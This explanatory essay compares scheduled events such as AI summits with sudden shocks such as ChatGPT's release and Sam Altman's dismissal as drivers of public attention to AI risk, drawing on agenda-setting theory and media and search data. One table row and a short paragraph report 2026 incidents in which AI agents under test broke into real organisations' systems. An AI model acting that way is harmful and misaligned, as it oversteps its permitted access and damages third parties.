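# Scheduled events and sudden shocks as sources of public attention to AI risk

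## The two kinds of events and how attention is measured

Public attention to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) tends to come in bursts around events. Some events, such as summits, report launches and legal deadlines, are scheduled long in advance. Others happen without warning. November 2023 had one of each. On 1 and 2 November, the British government hosted an AI safety summit, scheduled months earlier, at Bletchley Park. On 17 November, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, which almost nobody outside the boardroom expected.

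Scheduled events and sudden shocks may differ in how much public attention they bring, how long it lasts, and how much of it concerns the risks of AI rather than the fortunes of the companies that build it. Comparing them requires a way to sort events and a way to measure attention. Political scientists have worked on how to sort events since the 1980s, mostly with disasters in mind.

### What counts as a focusing event

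The term "focusing event" comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who asked in his 1984 book on US policymaking why some issues reach the government's agenda and others never do. Kingdon described three parallel streams: problems, proposed policies and politics. When they join, a policy window opens, a limited period in which a proposal has a better chance than usual of being adopted. Problems often need a push to get that far, which could come from a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine.

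This is a loose idea. By its terms a senator's first evening with a chatbot could count as a focusing event. Thomas Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, proposed to drop symbols and personal experiences, since neither happens at a definite time and place, and to keep only the crisis that knocks everything else off the agenda. His own definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote from a book of 1997, comes to five conditions:

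- The event is sudden. An earthquake gives no warning at all, a hurricane a few days.
- It is relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals that harm could follow. The harm can be open to argument: the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed no one by most accounts, and the industry presented it as proof that the safety systems had worked.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest.
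- Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

Birkland calls an event that meets these conditions a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell in advance how much attention it will draw. He looks for effects over the following two years. He also excludes anything that a party to the debate can plan, such as a protest rally, because planning gives that party an advantage. He is interested in the scramble to explain an event for which no one had an explanation ready.

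Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes a condition about place, but harm from AI is seldom confined to one place. Without that condition, a focusing event is a sudden, rare event that reveals actual or possible harm and becomes known to the public and policymakers at the same time. A summit can never be a focusing event, however much front-page coverage it gets, because it is a scheduled event, one whose date the public knows well in advance. Many AI events fit neither description because their organisers plan them but the public does not expect them. These are called timed announcements, and they include open letters and researchers' public resignations.

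The definition sorts events by kind and does not predict how much attention they get. DeLeo and colleagues, Birkland among them, showed this with COVID-19, which dominated the agenda despite failing most of the definition's conditions. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden, since Chinese officials reported the first cluster on 31 December 2019 and wide American coverage began only in February and March. It also had no boundaries, and American health officials knew of it before the general public did. DeLeo and colleagues counted *New York Times* stories and *Congressional Record* entries quarterly from 1995 to 2020, and fitted a regression for count data with the case numbers of each epidemic as predictors. COVID-19 had by far the largest effect of any disease. Its coefficient in the newspaper model was 3.394, which they interpret as a rise of more than 300 percent in stories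 for each standard deviation in cases (about 1.7 million). The coefficient in this type of model is ordinarily a logarithm, which would make the rise about thirtyfold.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described a five-stage cycle of public attention, including what happens after the alarm. He wrote while American interest in the environment was high, and he wanted to know how long it could last.

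1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists and some experts may be alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than later, when public interest arrives.
2. Alarmed discovery follows, often after dramatic events; Downs had the American riots of 1965 to 1967 in mind. The public becomes frightened and, in the same moment, confident that somebody can solve the problem quickly.
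3. People then learn what a solution would cost. Often the problem comes from arrangements that benefit them, as smog comes from the cars that take them to work.
4. Interest declines. Some people lose heart, some push the thought away because it threatens them, and some get bored, while a newer issue is entering its own second stage.
5. The post-problem stage is a long twilight of "lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

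The fifth stage differs from the first because governments may have set up agencies and programmes while interest was high, and these usually survive. Downs gave the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, created as part of the War on Poverty in the 1960s, which was still operating after poverty had faded as a central public issue. An issue that has been through the cycle can also regain public interest from time to time, or become linked to the problem that replaced it. Downs concluded that such issues "almost always receive a higher average level of attention" than problems the public has yet to discover. If he was right, a burst of attention can have lasting effects even after the public loses interest, provided that somebody builds an institution while attention is high.

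Downs based this on observation, without counts. For *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 changes to the structure of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982 (bodies founded, replaced or abolished) and sorted them by policy area and decade. In five areas whose peaks they dated to the 1940s or 1960s, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it.

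The average makes the claim look somewhat stronger than it is. Transport rose only from 16 or 17 percent of its total activity per decade to 19 percent. Housing, which also peaked in the 1940s but is not among the five, shows no gain. Areas that peaked in the 1930s or 1970s are excluded because the data do not cover enough years on both sides of the peak. The founding and merging of agencies measures what government does, so it is good evidence that institutions outlast the peak but weaker evidence that the public keeps paying attention.

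Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle. The likely ones hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting, or no longer are. AI risk arguably has the first two traits for now, since most people have not suffered from it and many of them like the products. It is less clear that AI risk has the third, because the riots held attention for as long as television showed them every night, and AI keeps producing exciting news.

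### The main AI events, sorted

Two questions separate the AI events that matter most here.

| Event | Did the public know the date in advance? | Did the event reveal harm? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | No | No; it revealed a capability | Sudden, but not a focusing event |
| Statement on extinction risk, 30 May 2023 | No, though its organisers did | No; it warned of possible harm | Timed announcement |
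| Bletchley summit, 1–2 November 2023 | Yes | No | Scheduled event |
| Dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, 17 November 2023 | No | Disputable; it exposed a conflict over who controlled a leading company | Sudden; a focusing event only on a generous reading |
| Resignation post by Jan Leike, a safety researcher at OpenAI, May 2024 | No | In part; it alleged neglect of safety | Timed announcement |
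| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Yes | No | Scheduled event |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Yes | No | Scheduled event |
| AI agent incidents, summer 2026 | No | Yes; agents broke into the systems of real organisations | Closest to a focusing event |
| Resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, September 2026 | No | No; it warned of possible harm | Timed announcement |

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 was sudden and, by most accounts, the largest single event in the public history of AI, but it harmed nobody. People discovered that a machine could hold a conversation, and they inferred any danger from what that suggested about future systems. The release can fairly be called a shock, but the theory built on oil spills and earthquakes does not automatically apply to it.

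The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement, a single sentence signed by researchers and company heads. The organisers had gathered the signatures beforehand and chosen the day, but readers had no warning. The statement disclosed its signatories' fear rather than an accident. Birkland's rule against planned events would exclude it even if it had disclosed an accident.

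The agent incidents of 2026, in which AI agents under test attacked outside organisations, come closest to Birkland's definition because they were sudden, had little precedent and had identifiable victims. The one difference is that the companies involved knew first and chose when to disclose the incidents, in one case months after the earliest breach, which made the news somewhat like a timed announcement.

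Scheduling an event also doesn't guarantee that it will focus on AI risk. Lawfare contrasts the summits in Britain and Seoul, which focused on safety, with the 2025 Paris meeting, which emphasized economic opportunity. An article about the Paris meeting counts as attention to AI, but whether it counts as attention to AI risk depends on its content, which makes attention to risk harder to measure.

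### What each measure counts

The usual measure of attention is an issue's share of news coverage, which is the number of articles that mention the issue divided by all articles in the same period. A war or an election lowers AI's share even if editors print as many AI stories as before. The choice of search words affects the measure more than such events do. In November 2023, a search for "OpenAI" would have returned thousands of articles about the company's boardroom dispute, while a search for "AI safety" would have missed articles that discussed the same dangers in other words.

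One remedy is to count coverage of the event and of the wider issue separately. The attention ratio is an event's effect on coverage of the issue divided by its effect on coverage of the event itself. If a summit adds 100 articles about the summit and 130 about AI risk, the ratio is 1.3, and at least 30 of the articles on risk are not about the summit. A dismissal that adds 1,000 articles about itself and 200 about AI risk has a ratio of 0.2. The dismissal brought more attention to AI risk than the summit did, but at least 800 of the articles about it were not about AI risk.

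Counts of interest in AI as a whole have the same problem, but more obviously. Gizmodo (2025) reported an analysis of posts that reached the top ten on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. In the first quarter of 2019, 39 of these posts were about AI, compared with 337 in the first half of the third quarter of 2025. The count rose steeply around the release of ChatGPT. It includes posts about product launches and programming tips, and does not show how many were about danger.

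View counts on social media are hard to compare because they cover different lengths of time and platforms may change how they rank posts. Jan Leike's post of May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team with a warning that the world was in peril, and his post reached about 1 million views in its first 48 hours. Jacob Coxon's post of September 2026, which Fortune (2026) describes as nearly identical to Leike's, passed 100 million within days. Still, Coxon's post drew more than sixteen times as many views as Leike's, which suggests that the reach of an announcement depends heavily on its timing.

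Search interest has the advantage that people show it unprompted. Nearly all studies take it from Google Trends, which reports an index and no raw numbers. Google draws a sample of searches, divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the result so that it runs from 0 to 100. For a single term over a chosen stretch of time, the index in week *t* is in effect

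index(*t*) = 100 × [*s*(*t*) / *S*(*t*)] ÷ (the largest value of *s* / *S* in the stretch),

where *s* is the number of sampled searches for the term and *S* the number of all sampled searches. A single large peak therefore shrinks every other week on the chart, and a 40 on one chart need not equal a 40 on another. Terms with few searches show up as zero. Google also adds random noise to protect privacy, which shows most on rare terms, and concedes that automated searches occasionally remain in the data. It warns against treating the index as a poll.

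"AI risk" is a rare search term, and its index showed an odd pattern in the summer of 2025. Searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June, stayed high through 1 August, and on 2 August fell back to the slow growth of earlier months. No event explains this well. The European Commission opened a consultation on its rules for high-risk AI systems on 6 June, but that was a day after the jump, and a technical consultation is unlikely to cause a worldwide surge. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" in July, which may have added a peak but cannot have caused a rise that began a month earlier. Some observers saw a record level of searches and concluded that the Grok episode had worked as a warning.

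Public interest normally fades over days or weeks, but this plateau ended overnight, which looks more like automated searching, or a change in how Google samples searches, than eight weeks of worry. Sampling faults do seem to occur. TickerTrends' *Correcting the Signal* describes an episode one October in which unrelated search terms surged together, with the same shape and timing. That does not settle what happened in June, because the episode fell in a different month and TickerTrends has a commercial interest in reporting such faults, since it sells corrected data. Plotting a few unrelated rare terms over the eight weeks of the plateau would be a useful check. Until somebody finds the cause, the jump is not reliable evidence of a burst of public attention, although taken at face value it would be among the longest on record.

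Polls measure concern and salience, which are different from attention. Concern is how worried people say they are, and it can stay level while attention rises or falls sharply. Salience is how highly people rank an issue against others, and it is usually measured with an open question about the most important problem facing the country. Because issues compete for that answer, a recession can push AI off the list without changing anyone's mind about AI. This happened to the environment. When Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, reviewed a decade of polling, it found that pollution had largely vanished from the lists of biggest problems, but support for environmental protection had lasted. According to the review, pollsters also seldom repeat the same question at regular intervals, which makes polls poorly suited to detecting a peak that lasts a week.

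Mentions in a legislature are more closely tied to policy. The *Congressional Record*, which records what members of the US Congress say on the floor, is a common proxy for the political agenda. Because Congress takes recesses, however, DeLeo and colleagues had to count mentions by quarter. Quarterly counts cannot separate mentions prompted by the Bletchley summit from those prompted by the dismissal at OpenAI, since both events fell in the same quarter. Giving a speech also takes little effort, and a rise in mentions may not lead to any law.

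### Height, duration and baseline

An event can change attention in three ways, whichever measure is used, and arguments about shocks and scheduled events often fail to distinguish them. *B*₀ is the average weekly level before the event, excluding weeks with other major events. *P* is the level in the highest week, and *B*₁ is the average in ordinary weeks after the burst has passed. The height of the peak is *P* − *B*₀. Its duration is the number of weeks before attention settles at an ordinary level again. The change in the baseline is *B*₁ − *B*₀, and Downs's claim about institutions is in effect that this change is usually positive.

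A small rise in the baseline, the ordinary level of coverage, is easy to overlook, but it can add more attention over a year than a large, brief spike. Suppose an issue takes up 2 of every 1,000 articles in an ordinary week. A scandal raises this to 20 for one week, and then it returns to 2. In another year, a modest event raises it from 2 to 6 for one week, and then it settles at 3. Over the 52 weeks starting with each event, the weekly increases above the original level add up to 18 for the scandal and 55 for the modest event (4 in the first week and 1 in each of the other 51).

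It is also the hardest of the three to attribute to a particular cause. Attention to AI was already growing, so the level after an event should be compared with the level the earlier trend would have reached, not with the level the day before. Events also overlap. Birkland's two-year window after the release of ChatGPT includes the extinction statement, the Bletchley summit, the dismissal at OpenAI and the Seoul summit. Any of these could have caused a higher baseline at the end of 2024, as could ChatGPT itself, which a great many people were using every week by then.

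## The case that shocks drive attention, and the release of ChatGPT

The case that shocks drive attention starts from how policy is made in ordinary times. Officials, companies and specialists settle most questions among themselves, and those who benefit from current arrangements have good reason to keep others out. A summit or a report launch rarely brings in outsiders, because insiders choose the date, the guests and the subject. A disaster can, because insiders did not choose it and the whole public may hear of it within a day. On this view, an issue without shocks will stay with the specialists however many meetings they hold.

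### How a disaster changes the agenda

Birkland has described the process step by step. One of his clearest cases is the grounding of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska in 1989.

A sudden event first reveals a failure. The Exxon Valdez spill did obvious damage, and television crews, by then able to broadcast live from Alaska, showed oiled birds and beaches in a place Americans thought of as untouched wilderness. Birkland suspects that the same spill in an industrial area would have been seen as just one more case of environmental damage.

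People outside the dominant coalition can then argue that current policy has failed, and that a measure they favour would have prevented the accident or made it less harmful. They usually had the measure ready long before the event.

Interest groups then mobilise. After the Alaska oil spill, environmental groups testified before congressional committees more often and named particular spills. Oil companies testified less often, and when they did, they discussed oil spills in general and avoided the Alaska one. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found similar efforts to expand or contain an issue after other disasters and industrial accidents. Most of the events also changed which issues dominated the field's agenda.

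Congress took up the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, credits public outrage with ending a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill cleanup legislation. Both sides know that such a chance is brief. Those who want change put forward as many ideas as they can while the public demands action, while their opponents only have to delay until people start counting the costs, the third stage of Downs's cycle. Birkland's example of such delay is the National Rifle Association, which responds to school shootings by saying that it is wrong to exploit a tragedy and unwise to legislate in haste.

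Policymakers may not learn from a shock. Birkland argues in *Lessons of Disaster* that learning requires affected citizens to organise first and people to debate new ideas. Policy can change before this happens, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The first major result was the Patriot Act, many of whose provisions the American right had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks started work more than a year after them, and the main changes were already in place by the time it reported.

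Birkland originally assumed that a disaster narrows the debate by showing what went wrong, but he now considers that account too mechanistic. The 1999 shooting at Columbine High School set off arguments about guns, video games, lax parenting and school budgets. Congress eventually approved harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for school security, which were among the few things it had the power to do. In Birkland's revised view, a shock can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it cannot create new politics by itself.

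### Why some disasters changed policy and others did not

Birkland compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and earthquakes fit the theory best. Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, lists sixteen laws, studies and programmes, most of them Californian, next to the earthquakes that prompted them. The Long Beach earthquake of 1933 led to stricter rules for school buildings the same year. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 led to laws on fault zones and hospitals within two years. Earthquakes abroad could also prompt legislation. California passed two laws in 1986 after the Mexico City earthquake of 1985.

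Birkland could find only one hurricane with as much influence on state policy: Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992 and exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of the building code. Florida tightened the code and set up a catastrophe fund. The United States had a national programme for earthquake hazards from 1977, but none for wind hazards until 2004.

Several things could explain the difference. People dread earthquakes more than hurricanes, which leave time to evacuate. Large earthquakes have struck California repeatedly, whereas hurricane damage is scattered over many states. Protecting against earthquakes is mostly a matter of engineering, but protecting against hurricanes often means restricting where people may build, which is unpopular.

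Birkland also stresses how many professionals were pressing for an earthquake programme. Seismologists had founded a society in 1906, structural engineers joined them over the following decades, and by the 1970s they had allies in the Senate and the White House. His analysis of congressional testimony shows that these people kept discussing the programme between disasters. Witnesses who named a particular earthquake talked mainly about relief, while those who named none talked mainly about the national earthquake programme. In hearings on hurricanes, witnesses talked mainly about relief whether or not they named a particular hurricane.

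The list of laws is weaker evidence than it looks, though. California's Seismic Safety Commission Act came four years after the San Fernando earthquake, well outside Birkland's two-year window. He attributes the national act of 1977 to several earthquakes, including the Alaska earthquake thirteen years earlier. In a state with this many earthquakes, almost any building safety law will follow one. The contrast with hurricanes is more convincing, because hurricanes were also frequent and destructive but few led to new laws.

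The comparison of Three Mile Island and the *Exxon Valdez* spill is about blame. Three Mile Island did no visible damage, and the nuclear industry was much more eager to testify about it than the oil industry was to discuss the spill. The two sides of the nuclear debate had also hardened their positions well before the accident. Birkland cites research by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones that dates the collapse of nuclear power in the United States to 1974, five years before Three Mile Island. Many people believe the accident caused the collapse, which shows how easily a famous shock can get the credit for a change that was already under way.

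### News coverage before and after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT harmed nobody, so it lacked the visible failure that begins Birkland's mechanism. If the theory applied strictly, the release would have attracted curiosity but little talk of danger.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers articles on AI published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023. ChatGPT was released in the middle of this period. The researchers searched 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. After removing duplicates and irrelevant pages, they had 5,846 articles, with 49,120 sentences that mention AI.

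They then used software to label each sentence with "semantic frames", which are types of situation with roles attached. For example, the word "warning" evokes the frame *Warning*, whose roles include a speaker and the topic they warn about. Ryazanov and colleagues picked out by hand the frames related to danger, such as *Warning*, *Risky situation* and *Weapon*, and compared how often they occurred before and after the release. The table gives their counts, and the ratios and last row are calculated from those counts.

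| | Six months before | Six months after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI per month | 132 | 842 | 6.4 |
| All frames | 48,972 | 371,183 | 7.6 |
| Danger-related frames | 861 | 8,146 | 9.5 |
| Danger-related share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% | 1.25 |
| Share of articles with a danger-related frame | 37.7% | 44.8% | 1.2 |
| Articles per month with a danger-related frame | about 50 | about 377 | 7.6 |

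The share of danger-related frames rose by less than half a percentage point, or 1.25 times, while the total number of frames grew 7.6 times, so the number of danger-related frames grew about 9.5 times. If the share had stayed at 1.76 percent, there would still have been about 6,500 danger-related frames after the release, compared with 861 before. More than three quarters of the increase therefore came from the growth in coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that somebody who reads only about AI would notice a modest change in tone, while somebody who reads the news in general would come across such themes far more often than before.

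The share also understates how much the tone changed, because a danger-related frame does not have to describe a danger from AI and could come from a sentence about, for example, software that detects fraud. Two annotators therefore read 400 sentences with such frames, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other did so in 31 and 67.5 percent. If these proportions hold for the whole collection, mentions of AI as a source of danger grew by a factor of very roughly 17 to 21.

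Most of the shift came from mentions of specific misuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams, and from unexplained references to "AI risks". Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most tasks as well as a person, appeared in about 1.9 percent of articles in both periods. The number of articles mentioning it rose from 15 to 100 only because there were more articles overall.

ChatGPT also drew more attention to AI in general than to its dangers. At most of the sites, between half and three quarters of the later articles mentioned it, or about 420 to 630 a month. Coverage of AI rose by 710 articles a month, for an attention ratio of 1.1 to 1.7. Articles with a danger-related frame rose by about 327 a month, for a ratio of 0.5 to 0.8.

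Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the growth in volume may be somewhat overstated. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles in the collection date from before the release, and the search engine could account for some of that imbalance. The shares should be less affected, unless Google also favours alarming articles.

### A rise that took months

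News coverage of a disaster usually peaks within days, but coverage of AI and ChatGPT was barely higher in the first full month after ChatGPT's release than in the week before it. For *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, Karanouh (2023) collected headlines about AI and ChatGPT from 100 popular outlets, mostly American and European. There were 173 between 23 and 30 November 2022 (about 22 a day), 748 in December (about 24 a day) and 2,716 in February (about 97 a day).

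The delay supports the objection that events after ChatGPT's release also drove the rise in attention. Microsoft relaunched its search engine Bing with OpenAI's technology in early February, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, in March, and Google opened its chatbot Bard to early testers on 21 March. Karanouh attributes part of the rise to these launches. Also in March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the largest models. The *Warning* frame occurred 37 times in the six months before ChatGPT and 845 times in the six months after, but it is not known how many of those warnings came from the letter.

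Defenders of the shock view can reply that the later events were mostly consequences of ChatGPT's release and so count as part of its effect. Google's executives reportedly declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and it's hard to imagine Bard appearing so early otherwise. I find this argument convincing for Bard and reasonably convincing for Bing, but weaker for GPT-4, which OpenAI would presumably have released anyway.

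Ryazanov and colleagues similarly make no formal causal claim about the change in language, but they think ChatGPT's release almost certainly caused the growth in coverage.

Another objection is that ChatGPT, unlike a flood, did not go away. About a million people tried it in its first week and 100 million were using it within two months, probably including many of the journalists who wrote about it. Attention may have lasted because of the product, regardless of how it was released. One reply is that disasters also have lasting effects. Birkland argues that large events become symbols that campaigners use for years, and Downs argues that agencies created in response can also last. But a symbol is a much weaker reminder than a tool that people open every day and that a company has an interest in promoting. The release is good evidence that an unscheduled event can greatly increase attention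 to AI, though it provides little evidence of how long attention would last after an event that left no product behind.

### Who led the debate

Outsiders and those in charge both seem to have gained after ChatGPT's release, whereas in Birkland's account a shock helps outsiders at the expense of those in charge. The frame *Leadership*, which in these articles mostly refers to executives, politicians and other people in power, rose from 0.6 to 1.1 percent of all frames. The heads of AI companies became more prominent, much as the nuclear industry was eager to speak after Three Mile Island, while the oil industry avoided attention after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. This makes sense if the event is a successful product, because the company responsible has reason to promote it as well as to answer for it.

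Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces on AI published from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 that were really about the subject. Three of the researchers read the pieces and classified each by whether its core argument concerned a short-term risk (a concrete problem in the near future), a long-term risk (a hypothetical or existential one) or no risk. The number of pieces rose from January 2023, and those on short-term risk increased most.

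Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces, people in companies 15 and politicians 14. None of the politicians wrote about long-term risk, and most of their pieces did not argue about risk at all. Academics wrote 8 of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote 4. None of the computer scientists wrote one. The numbers are small, and several columns of the published table are off by one or two. Opinion pages also favour academics somewhat, because a minister who wants attention can call a press conference instead.

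Even so, the Swedish case suggests that a shock can increase public attention to AI without prompting much debate in parliament. The release of ChatGPT gave academics an audience, but Bruinsma and colleagues describe the national parliament as relatively quiet on AI. Legislation was a matter for the European Union, where ChatGPT did affect the AI Act.

Studies from other countries show that attention to AI can grow without more attention to its risks. In South Korea, Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, collected 56,468 articles on generative AI from January 2023 to June 2024, along with 68,393 of the most popular reader comments. Coverage rose steadily, with sudden spikes. The six largest topics were about business, robots, chipmakers and the stock market, although together they account for only about 12 percent of the sentences. The comments were gloomier,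 but readers brought their own grievances to the subject, and the main themes included the regulation of games, losses on cryptocurrency and fake news. Because the collection starts after ChatGPT's release, it cannot show how much the release changed.

Headlines in English were not especially negative either. Software classified only 19 percent of the headlines Karanouh studied as negative. That figure is probably too low, since the software classified as positive a headline about a chatbot that could take the reader's job. When Karanouh labelled the headlines about jobs by hand, she found nearly twice as many negative ones as the software had.

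News outlets also differ in which dangers of AI they cover. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to sort the harms reported in English-language news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common overall, but they were much less common in India and Israel than in the other four countries. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use and left-leaning ones about socioeconomic and environmental harms. After a shock as large as ChatGPT's release, everyone may talk about the dangers of AI but focus on different ones.

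### The shocks that drew no attention

The release of ChatGPT and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill are well known because they attracted attention, so they are weak evidence that shocks usually do. Birkland concedes that researchers like him tend to choose fields prone to disaster and may in effect be selecting cases by their outcome. He suggests looking for events that had less effect than others of the same size.

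Many developments in AI could have caused a sudden rise in public attention. Several image generators became available to the public in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. They were new, impressive and open to misuse. Newspapers ran many stories with AI-generated images of celebrities at 70, but coverage did not surge as it did later.

Most actual harms have received even less attention. To choose their search terms, Allaham and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, and retrieved 2,724 articles about 529 incidents between January 2017 and June 2023, or about five articles per incident. The true average for these incidents is higher because the database does not contain every article about them, but the database also leaves out incidents that nobody reported.

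Those who hold that shocks drive attention can reply that Birkland did study disasters that changed little, including hurricanes, and could explain why. They can also make the weaker claim that large rises in attention seldom happen without a shock, even if not every shock causes one. Forgotten incidents are not evidence against this claim, but a large rise that began with a scheduled event would be. The weaker claim is also less useful for prediction, since the next AI incident added to the database will probably get about as much coverage as most of the 529 before it.

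## The 2023 extinction statement and the OpenAI board crisis

Two events in 2023 fit poorly with the view that shocks drive attention to the risks of AI. The extinction statement of 30 May put the danger on the front page of the *New York Times* although nothing had gone wrong. Sam Altman's dismissal in November was very sudden, but much of the public interest that followed was in who would run OpenAI.

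### One sentence and its signatories

The signatories of the 22-word statement declare that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, and they propose nothing further. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the *New York Times* that a list of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* (2023). The statement's brevity allowed people to sign it even though they disagreed about what the danger would look like and how to stop it.

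The statement's signatories mattered more than its wording. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. No leader of Meta signed. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, a sensible precaution after false names had appeared on the pause letter in March. It then released everything on a single Tuesday, and *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories that day.

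Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had been giving similar warnings for years before the May 2023 statement. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for articles that mention both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers, with a marked rise from around 2017. The May 2023 statement was news because the heads of the three leading AI companies signed it.

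Editors also had reason to think readers wanted such stories. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an essay critical of this coverage, gives examples from the months around the statement. A *Guardian* journalist reported that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its companion on best cases. Microsoft's technology chief said a reporter's account of an unsettling conversation with the Bing chatbot was one of the most-read stories in *New York Times* history. These are anecdotes from people with a stake in the subject, but they suggest that the statement succeeded partly because ChatGPT had already created interest in AI.

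Some of the press was already tired of warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted that experts had come together "again", two months after the pause letter. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* featured critics who pointed to present harms such as stolen data and exploited labour. The linguist Emily Bender accused the industry of shouting about a monster to distract people from its own practices. This criticism also concerned what AI might do and who should answer for it, so articles containing it belong in a count of articles on AI risk.

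### The official response

The Center for AI Safety's newsletters are a convenient but generous record of how governments responded to the statement. A week after the release, the center reported that Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, had shared the statement and written that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, had laughed at a question about extinction a few months earlier, but when a reporter asked her about the statement, she replied that the country had to mitigate the risks of AI before it could seize the opportunities. *AISN #28* (2023), the center's review of the year, adds that the president of the European Commission quoted the statement in full in her September State of the Union address.

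The Center concludes that the statement "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders" in the United States and Britain. Some of its evidence is weak. It cites an American research plan that calls for work on existential risk, but the White House appears to have released that plan on 23 May, a week before the statement. Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies on 24 May. By 8 June, *The Times* was reporting that the United States would join his summit on "existential" AI risk, which left very little time for the statement to have led to the summit. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that, after the statement, leaders who were already interested in the subject could discuss extinction in public without sounding odd, and could quote the industry when they did.

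### How long interest lasted

Public interest faded much sooner than official interest. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that the statement appears to be the most successful attempt so far to draw public and media attention to the extreme risks of AI. But they find little strong evidence that it or any other warning from prominent people increased public interest in regulation.

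Their evidence is worldwide Google Trends data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, from a very low base, and have remained extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose alongside searches for "AI suicide" as the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" peaked then, as they had after two earlier deaths.

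Trippenbach and colleagues chart "AI regulation" only alongside the suicide searches, which could hide a small rise in interest after the statement. Google scales all the terms on a chart to the highest point that any of them reaches, so if "AI suicide" stands at 100 in August 2025, a term that doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 in June 2023 would look flat. The chart is good evidence that the statement aroused far less interest in regulation than the deaths did, but poor evidence that it aroused none. A chart of "AI regulation" alone for the summer of 2023 would be a better test.

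Trippenbach and colleagues attribute a smaller 2025 peak in searches for "AI extinction" to the suicide story, but their dates also fit this explanation poorly, because they place the peak in mid-August and the story in late August. Small changes in searches for rare terms are suspect in this period, since the unexplained plateau in searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" had ended only on 2 August. Trippenbach and colleagues call search data volatile and merely illustrative.

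News coverage also suggests that the burst of attention was short. *Framing Generative AI Governance in Online News* (Couaran, Pathania and Nair, 2026) covers 1.1 million online articles from November 2022 to June 2026 that mention both generative AI and some aspect of its governance. It uses keywords and a language model to detect six frames, including risk and safety. The monthly index for the risk and safety frame was 0.41 in April 2023, 0.35 in May, 0.31 in June and 0.43 in July. The index has no stated unit, so it is useful only for comparing months. The statement came out on 30 May, so any effect should appear in June, but the index was lower that month than in April. A week-long burst could still disappear in a monthly average. The index also measures emphasis within coverage of AI governance, so it cannot show whether the volume of coverage grew.

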